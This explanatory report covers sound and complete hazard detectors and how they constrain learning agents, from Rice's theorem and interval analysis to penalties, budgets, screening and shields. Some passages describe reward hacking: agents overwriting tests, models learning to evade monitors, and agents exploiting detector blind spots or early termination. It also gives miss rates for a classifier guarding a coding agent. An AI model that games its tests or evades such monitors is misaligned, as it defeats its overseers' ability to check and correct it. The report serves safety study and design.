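# Sound versus complete hazard detectors as constraints on learning agents

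## What makes a hazard detector sound or complete?

A hazard detector is a procedure that marks some of the states an agent could enter, or some of the actions it could take, as dangerous. Engineers attach detectors to systems that learn by trial and error because such systems sometimes cause collisions, leak passwords or delete files. In this report, a detector is sound if it marks every dangerous state or action, and complete if it marks no harmless ones. Most working detectors fall short of at least one of these standards, and which one they fall short of affects what an agent learns under them.

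A learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many attempts so that behavior that earned reward becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. If a warehouse robot earns a point per parcel and receives no penalty for bumping into people, a collision reduces its total reward only by taking up time. A designer can use a hazard detector to add the missing penalty or to block dangerous actions outright.

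### The hazard set and the flagged set

Let H, the hazard set, contain the states or actions that are truly dangerous, and let F, the flagged set, contain those that the detector marks. Judging the detector requires a definition of "truly dangerous". *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) calls a state safe if at least one policy, started there, will never lead to a failure. A car two meters from a wall at highway speed is already in an unsafe state, even though it has not crashed yet, because no policy can avoid a crash from there. The paper also defines dangerous actions, called faults, which a policy takes in a safe state and which can lead to an unsafe one. H can therefore hold states, or actions in particular states, depending on what the designer wants to catch.

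Danger can also be a matter of degree. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use a toy example of a car on a road with dry and icy stretches. The sensor can detect a dry road, but it reads "icy" both on ice and when the car has slid off the road. After the readings dry, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 10%. After dry, icy, icy, it is 13/22, or about 59%. With a danger threshold of 25%, only the longer sequence is a hazard. With a threshold of 5%, both sequences are hazards.

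Once H is fixed, the definitions are short:

- A detector is **sound** if H ⊆ F, meaning that it flags every hazard.
- A detector is **complete** if F ⊆ H, meaning that it flags only hazards.

Setting the truth against the verdict gives four cases, two of them errors.

| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | caught hazard | missed hazard |
| **Safe** | false alarm | safe case let through |

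A sound detector misses no hazards, so its flagged set F is an over-approximation of H, containing all of H and possibly more. A complete detector raises no false alarms, so F is an under-approximation, lying inside H and possibly leaving some of it out. A detector that is both has F = H, which is rarely possible in problems richer than the toy road. On the toy road, an alarm that goes off after two icy readings in a row makes no mistakes at the 25% threshold, over the short runs of readings that van der Maas and Junges consider.

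Research on shields, which stop flagged actions before the agent carries them out, uses the same two ideas under slightly different names. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls a shield sound if it guarantees that the agent will meet its requirement. A sound shield is also "minimally interfering" if it disables or replaces an action only when taking that action would make the requirement impossible to guarantee. Because a minimally interfering shield must be sound, it corresponds to F = H, not to completeness alone.

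### A thousand plans

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans, of which 100 are hazardous and the rest are safe. Detector A flags all 100 hazardous plans but also 300 safe ones, so it is sound but incomplete. Detector B flags no safe plans but only 80 of the hazardous ones, so it is complete but unsound.

Both labels are all-or-nothing, and either one is cheap to earn. The software engineer Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, gives the example of a bank that looks for credit card fraud. If the bank rejects every transaction, no fraud gets through and its detector is sound. If it accepts every transaction, it never troubles an honest customer and its detector is complete. Neither bank would keep its customers for long. So the labels need numbers beside them, and three will do for most purposes:

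- Miss rate: the share of hazards that the detector does not flag, or missed hazards divided by all hazards.
- False-alarm rate: the share of safe cases that it flags, or false alarms divided by all safe cases.
- Precision: the share of flags that are right, or caught hazards divided by everything flagged.

| Detector | Plans flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
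| A | 400 | 0/100 = 0% | 300/900 = 33.3% | 100/400 = 25% |
| B | 80 | 20/100 = 20% | 0/900 = 0% | 80/80 = 100% |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% | undefined |

Detector A raises a false alarm on a third of the safe plans, and three quarters of its flags are false alarms. Both figures describe the same 300 plans, but the first is a share of all safe plans and the second is a share of all flags. Unlike the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, precision also depends on how common hazards are. If only 10 of the 1,000 plans were hazardous and A kept the same miss and false-alarm rates, it would flag 10 hazards and 330 safe plans, and its precision would drop from 25% to about 3%. An engineer who hears that 97% of a detector's flags are wrong may conclude that the detector is bad, when the cause may be that hazards are rare.

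Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide. B scores 98% and A scores 70%. The detector that flags nothing scores 90%, although it misses every hazard and A misses none. Accuracy gives a missed hazard and a false alarm equal weight, but the reason for separating soundness from completeness is that one of these errors may be worse than the other.

Measuring how sound a detector is can also mislead, because Meyer gives two formulas that measure different things. The first is recall, the share of hazards that the detector catches, which is 1 minus the miss rate. For B it is 80%. The second is the share of safe cases among everything the detector lets through. B lets through 920 plans, of which 900 are safe, so by this measure it is 97.8% sound. Both figures are 100% when the detector misses no hazards, but otherwise they can differ widely, and the second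 is higher for B in large part because there are so many safe plans. The miss rate is the better measure of how far a detector is from soundness.

### Why the labels swap

The labels change if the designer uses the same detectors to find safe plans, by listing every plan a detector did not flag. A's list has 600 plans, all of them safe, but leaves out 300 other safe plans. As a finder of safe plans, A is complete because it lists only safe plans, and unsound because it misses some. B's list has 920 plans, which include all 900 safe ones and 20 hazards. As a finder of safe plans, B is therefore sound and incomplete.

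Meyer calls this duality and illustrates it with dead code, the parts of a program that can never run. Suppose an analyzer wrongly reports that some live code is dead. If the analyzer is a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, the report is a false alarm and the analyzer is incomplete. If it is part of a compiler that deletes dead code, the same report causes the compiler to delete working code, and the analyzer is unsound. Meyer concludes that soundness has no absolute definition. An analyzer can be called sound or complete only after people have said which cases they count as violations.

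Authors also disagree about which word goes with which kind of detector error. "Sound" comes from mathematical logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments (Xie, Naik and colleagues, *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*). For a detector, that seems to mean "no false alarms". A reader of Meyer's blog version of *Soundness and completeness* objected on these grounds that a sound tool should report *only* errors and a complete one *all* errors. Meyer replied that a pass, not a warning, corresponds to a proof. If passing a program amounts to proving it free of errors, then a sound tool passes only error-free programs, which means that it flags every program with an error. In terms of sets, "everything outside F is outside H" is equivalent to "H ⊆ F".

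The reply is correct only for someone who relies on the absence of a flag. In the lecture slides *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis keeps the logician's rule that an analysis is sound if its claims are true, so soundness depends on what is being claimed. If the claim is "these bugs are real", a sound tool raises no false alarms, and if the claim is "there are no other bugs", a sound tool misses nothing. A sound verifier is therefore a complete bug finder. On this reading, A is sound for someone who acts on the absence of a flag, and B is sound for someone who acts on its flags.

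Each field tends to have its own customary meaning of "sound". According to the abstract of Smaragdakis's 2016 talk *From Soundiness to Soundness*, the word typically means catching all bugs in static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and warning only of true bugs in dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs. Two 2026 papers on data races show the difference. A data race occurs when one thread of a program uses a piece of memory while another thread is changing it, with nothing to coordinate them. In *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs*, Bund, Erhard and colleagues (2026) call a static analysis sound if it flags every potential race, which typically means it also raises false alarms. In *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races*, Zhang (2026) works on dynamic analysis and calls a type of race sound if its presence in a recorded run shows that the program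 really can have a data race.

The disagreement over these terms is old, and nobody seems to be resolving it. At a 2005 workshop on bug-finding tools, Xie and colleagues used "soundness" to mean detecting all possible errors of a certain class. At the same workshop, Godefroid (2005), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, called for tools that find "sound bugs", meaning bugs that can occur. Kim (2026), in *Fuzzing*, a university lecture on computer security, teaches that soundness guarantees no false positives and completeness guarantees no false negatives, which is the reverse of Meyer's usage. Claire Dross and Boris Yakobowski, who build analyzers at the software company AdaCore, warn in Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* (2018) that people sometimes call tools that miss bugs "sound", meaning only that every finding is real. A buyer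 who wants detector A and relies on the word "sound" may therefore get detector B.

### The convention, and what to do with "false positive"

From here on, "sound" means H ⊆ F and "complete" means F ⊆ H, whatever terms a cited paper uses. Some work on learning agents already uses the terms this way. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learned verifiers that check a language model's reasoning step by step. It calls accepting an incorrect step a soundness error and flagging a correct one a completeness error. If incorrect steps are the hazards, soundness errors are missed hazards and completeness errors are false alarms.

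The term "false positive" causes the most trouble because its meaning depends on what a tool is meant to detect. A hazard detector is meant to detect hazards, so its false positives are false alarms. Many language models, however, learn from an answer-checker, a program that rewards a response if it classifies the answer as correct. The checker is meant to detect *correct* answers, so its false positives are wrong answers that get rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, defines the false-positive rate as the probability that an incorrect response is rewarded, and the false-negative rate as the probability that a correct response is rejected. If wrong answers are the hazards and rejection is the flag, these are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, respectively.

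The survey includes two checkers that graded answers to MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. One followed fixed rules and had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. In the present terms, it missed no wrong answers but raised false alarms on 10.4% of the right ones, so on this sample it behaved like detector A. The other, a language model acting as the judge, had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. It missed a third of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on about a sixth of the right ones, so it is neither sound nor complete. The rule-based checker could still be unsound, because soundness covers every possible case and not only those in the sample. Gupta and Joshi also describe an audit of mathematics checkers that found a configuration which accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, an error that a test set with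 only small answers would not have exposed.

The same phrase has the opposite meaning in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the AI company's coding agent, such as deleting shared files or using credentials that the user never offered. The positives here are the dangerous actions, so the false-positive rate is a false-alarm rate and the false-negative rate is a miss rate. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by the agent. The false-negative rate was 17%, but it is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, about nine of which got through.

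## Why is a detector rarely both?

The classifier that guards Claude Code let some dangerous actions through and blocked some harmless ones. Better training data might reduce both kinds of error. But a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no detector can eliminate both if it has to judge arbitrary programs.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has such a property. One example is whether running a script deletes the user's files. The theorem does not cover whether the script contains the word *delete*, because that is a property of its text, which any text editor can check.

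The proof for file deletion is short. It relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose someone has built a detector D that always gives the right verdict on whether a program will delete the user's files. Take any program T, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T in an isolated copy of the machine, where it cannot touch the user's files.
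2. Delete the user's files.

The new program reaches step 2 and deletes the files if T halts, but never reaches that step if T runs forever. So D flags the new program exactly when T halts, and anyone with D could solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, D cannot exist. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, use the same method for a harmless property, whether a variable always equals 17. Their program sets the variable to 17, runs T, and then changes the variable to 18.

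The proof rules out a detector that always answers, misses nothing and raises no false alarms. Giving up any one of these makes the other two possible, and *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) lists the same options. For example, a detector could run the program in a sandbox and flag it when it deletes a file. This detector makes no mistakes, but it may wait forever for a safe program to finish. A one-hour time limit guarantees an answer, but the detector must then either pass or flag every program still running. If it passes them, it is complete but unsound, because it misses a program that waits 61 minutes before deleting a file. If it flags them, it is sound but incomplete, because it flags slow, harmless programs.

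The difficulty remains even for programs that always halt, as Møller and Schwartzbach prove, unless the program takes no input, in which case one can run it to the end and look. Suppose a procedure P takes any program that halts on every input and correctly decides whether some input makes it fail. From any program T, we can build a program S that simulates T reading T's own code, for as many steps as S's input has characters, and fails if and only if T accepts within that time. S always halts because the length of its input limits the simulation. Some input makes S fail exactly when T accepts its own code, because a long enough input allows T enough steps to finish.

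Now let M be the program that takes T's code as input, builds S, runs P on S, and accepts if P reports that S cannot fail. M accepts T's code exactly when T does not accept its own code. Given its own code, M therefore accepts exactly when it does not accept, which is a contradiction, so P cannot exist either. A single input can be checked by running the program, but there are infinitely many inputs.

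### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about a single procedure that must work for all programs. Each particular program still has a right answer, and people often find it. But even a tiny program can be hard to judge. Møller and Schwartzbach describe one that reads three whole numbers and checks whether their cubes add up to 42. If a match counted as a hazard, nobody could have said between 1954 and 2019 whether the program was hazardous. A match does exist, but finding it took more than a million hours of computing. Designers can also restrict which programs they need to judge. According to Cousot, industry uses analyzers that raise very few or no false alarms on specific families of programs and properties.

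Finite systems are decidable too. A detector can start from the initial state and follow every possible transition until no new states turn up. It then has the exact set of reachable states and can check whether any are hazardous. Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

The obstacle for finite systems is the number of states. A robot on a 10 × 10 grid has 100 possible positions. With five people who can each be anywhere on the grid, there are 100⁶ states, or a trillion. Each additional person multiplies the number by 100. A program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory contents, a number with 2,467 digits. Model checking, or exhaustive verification of a finite model, can avoid visiting states one at a time, but Cousot warns that it may still "explode combinatorially". Designers of large systems therefore usually have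 to approximate, even where an exact answer exists.

### Over-approximation: interval analysis

Interval analysis replaces the set of values that a variable can take with an interval that contains them all. An analyzer can then run the program once on intervals, where a tester would have to run it on every number separately. The rules for addition and subtraction are:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

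[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 10, and a program computes y = x − x and then divides 1 by y + 5.

| Expression | Interval analysis | True values |
|---|---|---|
| x | [0, 10] | 0 to 10 |
| y = x − x | [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10] | 0 |
| y + 5 | [−5, 15] | 5 |
| 1 / (y + 5) | flagged, because [−5, 15] contains 0 | 1/5 |

The flag is a false alarm, since y + 5 is always 5. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) explains that interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, which is known as the dependency problem. The calculation above is right for the difference between *two* numbers from 0 to 10. Ramon Moore proved in 1966 that the interval is exact if the expression is continuous and each variable occurs in it at most once. Here one can rewrite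 x − x as 0, but the expressions in real problems tend to be complicated, with variables that occur many times.

In exchange, the analysis misses no hazards. Every rule produces an interval containing all the true results, so by induction every computed interval contains every value the program can produce at that point. If the program had divided by y + 20, the interval would have been [10, 30]. The analysis would have raised no flag, which would have proved that no run divides by zero. The same arithmetic works on neural networks, which consist mostly of additions and multiplications.

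Separate intervals also lose relations between variables. In an example from Møller and Schwartzbach, a program either opens a file and sets a marker to 1, or leaves the file closed and sets the marker to 0. Later it closes the file only if the marker is 1. An analyzer that tracks the file and the marker separately records that the file may be open or closed and the marker may be 0 or 1. This record allows a closed file with a marker of 1, so the analyzer warns that the program may close a file that is not open. Keeping a separate record for each value of the marker removes the false alarm, but 20 such markers could require 2²⁰ (about a million) records.

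Loops cause a third loss. If a loop keeps adding 1 to y, the analyzer computes [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on without end. Designers make it stop with widening, which raises the upper bound to the next value on a short fixed list ending in infinity. With the list 0, 1, 7, ∞, the intervals become [0, 1], [0, 7] and [0, ∞], and the analysis finishes. If the loop adds 1 only while y is below 17, the true range is 0 to 17. An analyzer that ignores this condition still ends with [0, ∞] and raises a false alarm if values above 100 are hazardous. An analyzer that uses the condition gets [0, 17] and avoids the false alarm.

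### Under-approximation: tests and bug-finders

A tester runs a program on some of its inputs. Any hazard that shows up is real, because it happened, but hazards on other inputs go unnoticed. Møller and Schwartzbach give a C program with many memory errors that occur only when it runs with exactly 42 arguments, so ordinary tests would almost certainly miss them.

Symbolic execution finds such cases more efficiently. The tool treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that lead down a particular path, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies them. If a program deletes files when 3x = 51, a random test on 32-bit numbers has about one chance in four billion of hitting the right x, while a solver returns 17 at once. Programs usually have too many paths to follow them all, so tools limit their search. For example, bounded model checking unrolls loops and recursion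 only to a fixed depth (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023, *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*), so it misses hazards beyond that depth.

In 2020 Peter O'Hearn published a logic for this kind of reasoning. The lecture course *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) presents it alongside Tony Hoare's older logic. A statement in either logic is about a program C, a set P of states in which the program may start, and a set Q of states in which it may end. A state assigns a value to every variable in the program.

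| | Hoare triple {P} C {Q} | Incorrectness triple [P] C [Q] |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Every outcome of running C from P lies in Q | Every state in Q is an outcome of running C from some state in P |
| In sets | outcomes ⊆ Q | outcomes ⊇ Q |
| Safe change to Q | enlarge it | shrink it |

Let C be the program "if x is even, set y to 42", started with y = 0. C can set y to 42, but the incorrectness triple [y = 0] C [y = 42] is invalid because its postcondition includes the state with y = 42 and x = 1, and C never ends in that state. The triple [y = 0] C [y = 42 and x is even] is valid. The corresponding Hoare triple is invalid because an odd x leaves y at 0.

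When Q is a nonempty set of error states, a valid incorrectness triple yields only true alarms, because every state in Q is the end of some real run that starts in P. A Hoare triple gives no such assurance, because its Q may contain states that no run reaches. *Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) gives the example of a program that requests memory and writes to it without checking whether the request succeeded. The Hoare triple "the program succeeds or crashes" is valid, but it would also be valid for a program that never crashes. The incorrectness triple whose Q contains only the crash is valid only if the crash is reachable.

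In terms of hazards, let R be the set of reachable states and B the set of bad ones, so that H = R ∩ B. A Hoare-style analysis computes a set R⁺ that contains R, and an incorrectness-style analysis computes a set R⁻ inside R. It follows that

R⁻ ∩ B ⊆ H ⊆ R⁺ ∩ B.

Flagging the set on the right gives a sound detector, and flagging the set on the left gives a complete one.

The two logics also differ in what an analysis can discard. In O'Hearn's summary, which Bruni and Gori reproduce, a proof of correctness must cover every path but may drop information along it, whereas a proof of incorrectness may drop whole paths but must keep the information along the rest. Interval analysis does not record that both occurrences of x have the same value, which is allowed in a proof of correctness. A bug-finder that ignored this would report a division by zero that cannot happen. But a bug-finder can skip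 nine paths out of ten, which helps such tools handle very large programs.

Incorrectness logic also has limits. An incorrectness triple shows that *some* starting state in P leads to the error, but not which one. Ascari and colleagues discuss a program that sets z to 42, the error, if x is even and y is odd. One can derive a valid incorrectness triple from "z = 11" to the error, although starting with z = 11, x = 0 and y = 0 is harmless. A detector that flagged every starting state with z = 11 would therefore raise false alarms. The logic that Ascari and colleagues propose instead requires every state in P to have at least one run that ends in Q. "x is even and y is odd" meets this requirement, so a detector that flags those starting states is complete. Incorrectness logic can also prove that a program can reach a bad state, but not that it can never reach a good one. It therefore cannot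 prove the bug in a shuffling program, described by Zilberstein and colleagues, that never produces one of the possible orders.

### Proofs that a bug is real

Language models have made false alarms a more pressing problem. They are good at finding subtle bugs, but they also report many that do not exist. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) reports that projects such as the download tool curl have announced that they are ending their rewards for bug reports. It proposes that the model submit a proof in an incorrectness logic with each report. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, then accepts or rejects the proof.

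Mizzle handles programs that run several threads at once, which are hard to test. One example is a stack, a list that threads add items to and take items from. If two threads add items at nearly the same moment, one item can overwrite the other. On an ordinary laptop processor, this often took more than a thousand runs to happen. In a proof, the author picks the order in which the threads take their steps and shows that this order loses an item, so the result does not depend on luck.

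In the experiments, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 had to prove that bugs existed in the programs it received. It succeeded in all three runs on every test case, at an average cost of under a dollar per bug. A separate search of a library of concurrent data structures found two unreported bugs. The main experiments measure how well the model proves bugs but provide little evidence of how well it finds them, because the prompts told it that each program was wrong.

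Moine and colleagues prove that their logic is both "sound" and "complete". They use "sound" to mean that the logic never justifies a false alarm, which this report calls completeness, and "complete" to mean that every incorrect execution has a proof. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the existence of a proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it, or that a search for one will end if the program is correct. A detector that flags a program only when a language model has supplied a valid proof is therefore complete in this report's sense, but it misses every bug that the model fails to prove.

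### Soundiness

Even tools that aim at soundness usually give up some of it on purpose. *In Defense of Soundiness*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, says that its authors know of no realistic whole-program analyzer that avoids doing so. It calls an analyzer "soundy" if it over-approximates most of a programming language but deliberately under-approximates a few features that experts know are difficult. The standard example is `eval`, a JavaScript command that runs text as code. A sound analyzer that cannot work out the text in advance has to assume that `eval` might do anything, so almost every line looks dangerous. A soundy analyzer may treat `eval` as if it did nothing.

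Xie and colleagues argue for unsound tools on economic grounds. A tool's users bear the harm from errors it misses, the computing time it takes, and the time they spend on its warnings. Requiring soundness eliminates the first but can increase the other two. Xie and colleagues expect unsound tools to come first in almost every area, as happened with type systems, which check that a program does not, say, treat a number as text. C and C++ had deliberately unsound type systems in the 1980s, and Java, the first widely used language with a type system meant to be sound, did not appear until the mid-1990s. The researchers expect sound tools to spread where soundness adds little expense or where one missed bug could be catastrophic, and they think most sound tools will need programmers to add some information by hand.

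Ascari and colleagues mention some evidence on the other side. Astrée, an analyzer, has automatically proved the absence of runtime errors in millions of lines of safety-critical C. This is compatible with the opinion piece because safety-critical code is a narrow class of programs, whose programmers tend to avoid the features that are hardest to analyze. Soundness seems to be practical when people write the program with the analyzer in mind.

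The weakness of soundiness is that its exceptions can be large. *In Defense of Soundiness* concedes that very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, so "sound except for `eval`" may exclude most of the programs people care about. The paper asks researchers to state their exceptions and measure how much they matter. The exceptions also produce systematic misses, because the analyzer overlooks the same feature every time. This may be tolerable when programmers use the feature for ordinary reasons, but that is harder to assume when whoever writes the code gains by getting past the analyzer.

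### From programs to agents

Rice's theorem applies directly to an agent that writes and runs scripts, because a detector has to predict what an arbitrary program will do to decide whether "run this script" belongs in H. But undecidability probably explains little of the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's classifier. Whether a user offered the agent a credential is a fact about the user, so judging it doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

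The hazards for a robot or a car depend on its physical surroundings, and any proof about them starts from a model. Cousot observes that a verification can be sound on the model and unsound on the system. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 meters per second and, in the model, brakes at 2 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 meter, so a detector that flags every state less than 1 meter from an obstacle is both sound and complete in the model. On a wet floor, the robot brakes at only 1 meter per second squared and needs 2 meters to stop. The detector then misses the hazardous states between 1 and 2 meters from an obstacle, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

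The proof shows that H_M ⊆ F, where H_M is the set of hazards in the model. Concluding that H ⊆ F also requires H ⊆ H_M, a claim about floors and brakes that people have to support by measurement. The designer can protect the robot by assuming that it brakes at anywhere between 1 and 2 meters per second squared, and flagging everything within 2 meters. That detector is sound on both floors, but on the dry one it raises false alarms between 1 and 2 meters. As with interval analysis, allowing for a wider range of conditions reduces misses but increases false alarms.

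Some false alarms about unknown surroundings are avoidable because they come from failing to track that an unknown value stays the same. *Reasoning About the Unknown in Static Analysis* considers a program that opens a file if the user types "y" and later closes it if that same input was "y". An analyzer that records the input only as "unknown" may treat it as "y" at the first check and as something else at the second, and so report that the file stays open. This is the x − x mistake again. Giving the unknown value a name, and requiring it to be the same at both checks, removes the false alarm. In a search for a common type of memory error in large C programs, the method built on this idea cut false alarms by a factor of about ten. A robot's detector could make the same mistake by assuming that an unseen crate is full at one step of a plan and empty at the next.

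Partial observation is different, because no bookkeeping or computing power can undo it. Suppose a hazardous state and a safe state produce the same sensor reading. A detector that sees only the reading must treat them alike. If it flags the reading, it raises a false alarm in the safe state, and if it doesn't, it misses the hazard. This can happen even in a world with only two states, where every question is decidable. A sound detector must flag every reading that *any* hazardous state can produce, while a complete one may flag a reading only if *all* the states that can produce it are hazardous. A detector can be both only if no hazardous state shares a reading with a safe one.

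The toy road of van der Maas and Junges shows how large these errors can be. Suppose a hazard means that the car is actually off the road, not just that the readings make this likely. After the readings dry, icy, icy, raising a flag is a false alarm 41% of the time, and not raising one is a miss 59% of the time. A second sensor that could tell ice from grass would remove both errors.

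## How does a detector constrain a learning agent?

Whether the car on the icy road learns to slow down depends on how the training system responds to a flag. The system can penalize the flagged action, end the attempt, limit the average number of flags, leave the flagged attempt out of the training data, or block the action before the agent carries it out. Missed hazards and false alarms have different consequences under each method.

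Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel through a short aisle and 6 points for delivering it by a longer route. People work in the short aisle, so driving through it is a hazard.

### Penalties and early endings

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each flag. With a penalty of 20, the short aisle earns 10 − 20 = −10 points, so the robot learns to take the long route. With a penalty of 3, the short aisle still earns 7, and the robot keeps using it. The agent learns to accept the penalty whenever the flagged action still earns more than the alternatives. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that agents with low penalties had the lowest running costs but broke the safety rules.

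If the detector misses the hazard, the robot earns the full 10 points and learns to use the aisle, as it would with no detector. If the detector falsely flags an empty aisle, the robot learns to take the long route and loses 4 points per delivery. The robot also learns nothing from a penalty until it has driven into the aisle, which is fine in a simulator but not among real people.

Another method is to end the episode (one run of the task) as soon as the detector raises a flag. The agent then loses all the reward it could have earned later. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but its size depends on when the flag occurs. In a shift of 20 deliveries, the robot loses 19 × 6 = 114 points of later reward if it is flagged on the first delivery and none if it is flagged on the last, so it can learn to use the short aisle at the end of every shift. If the designer deducts points for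 time and gives the robot little other reward, the robot loses fewer points when the episode ends early, and it can learn to trigger flags on purpose.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that an ideal policy never violates the constraints, so episodes can end at a violation and the agent doesn't need to learn what to do afterward. *CaT* (2024), a paper on walking robots, objects that an agent whose episodes always end at a violation never learns to recover from one. It makes the probability of ending the episode proportional to the size of the violation, so the episode usually continues after a small one.

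When an alarm ends the episode, a missed hazard lets the agent continue and keep collecting reward. A false alarm can do more damage than it would under a penalty, because it stops the agent from exploring anything beyond the flagged state. If a detector wrongly flags the only door to the loading bay, every episode that reaches the door ends there, and the robot never learns to load a truck.

### A budget for flags

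In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a budget d for the expected number of flags and looks for the policy that earns the most reward within it. A common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable penalty. Training changes the policy to increase

expected reward − λ × (expected flags − d)

and meanwhile raises λ when flags exceed the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when they fall short.

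Suppose the budget is one flag per ten deliveries. The two routes balance at λ = 4, the difference between their rewards. The best policy uses the whole budget because flagged deliveries earn more points. It therefore takes the short aisle on exactly 10% of deliveries and averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 points per delivery.

Missed hazards do not count against the budget. If the detector misses half of the trips through the aisle at random, the robot can use the aisle on 20% of its deliveries and still average one flag per ten deliveries. Systematic misses are worse, because if the detector never flags a robot that enters from the north, the budget places no limit on entering from there. False alarms have the opposite effect, since they count harmless trips against the budget.

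Even with a perfect detector, a limit on the average allows some hazards. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can permit rare catastrophes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) points out that violations can also cancel out when the cost measures how far the agent is above or below a limit. A robot that drives 1 meter per second too fast for a minute, then 1 meter per second below the limit for another minute, has a total violation of zero. The paper instead counts only the excess at each step.

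### Screening

Screening drops flagged attempts from the training data. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists screening and penalties as ways to use a detector when training language models. In their training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and attempts that score above the average of the 16 are made more likely.

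A group of four attempts at a programming task shows the difference. Suppose the agent cheats in two of them by overwriting the tests, solves the task honestly in one, and fails in one. An attempt earns 3 points if it passes the tests, even by cheating, and 0 if it fails. The detector catches one of the cheats, and the penalty lowers its score to −3. The table shows each attempt's score minus the group's average.

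| Attempt | No detector | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, flagged | +0.75 | −3.75 | dropped |
| Cheat, missed | +0.75 | +2.25 | +1 |
| Honest success | +0.75 | +2.25 | +1 |
| Honest failure | −2.25 | −0.75 | −2 |

A penalty makes the flagged cheat less likely. Screening stops reinforcing that cheat but doesn't directly discourage it. Both methods reinforce the missed cheat more strongly than training without a detector would, because the flagged cheat no longer raises the average reward.

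If the detector had flagged the honest success instead, a penalty would have taught the model to avoid a correct solution, while screening would only have wasted it. Screening therefore does less harm when the detector raises false alarms, but the model also learns less from it when the detector is right. A strong signal can also lead the model to evade the detector. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, detectors that gave the model more information suppressed cheating better, but the model learned to evade them more often.

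### Blocking

The remaining method is to block flagged actions with a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. The agent never tries anything else, so it gets no evidence about what a blocked action would have done. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a flagged choice with a safe one.

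Replacement raises the question of which action should get the credit. Suppose the robot chooses the short aisle, the shield sends it the long way, and it earns 6 points. The training system has three main options:

- It can record a punishment for choosing the short aisle, which teaches the robot to avoid it.
- It can record 6 points for the short aisle. The two routes then look equally good, and the robot has no reason to stop choosing the aisle.
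- It can record 6 points for the long route, which is what the robot actually did.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the first two and conclude that the shield must stay on after training in either case. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in their overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the third because it keeps each reward with the action that earned it. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this option may suit off-policy algorithms better, since they can learn from actions the current policy did not choose.

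A shield doesn't block a hazard that the detector misses, so the robot goes down the aisle, earns 10 points and learns to do it again. But a false alarm restricts the agent more under a shield than under a penalty, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas no reward can lift a block.

### How to build a shield

A shield that waits until the danger is visible will often act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore compute, before training begins, which actions could lead to trouble later. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 liters. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and 0 to 1 liters per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how to save energy within these rules. The construction has five steps:

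1. Write an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It can leave out whatever does not affect safety, such as the heater's energy use, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
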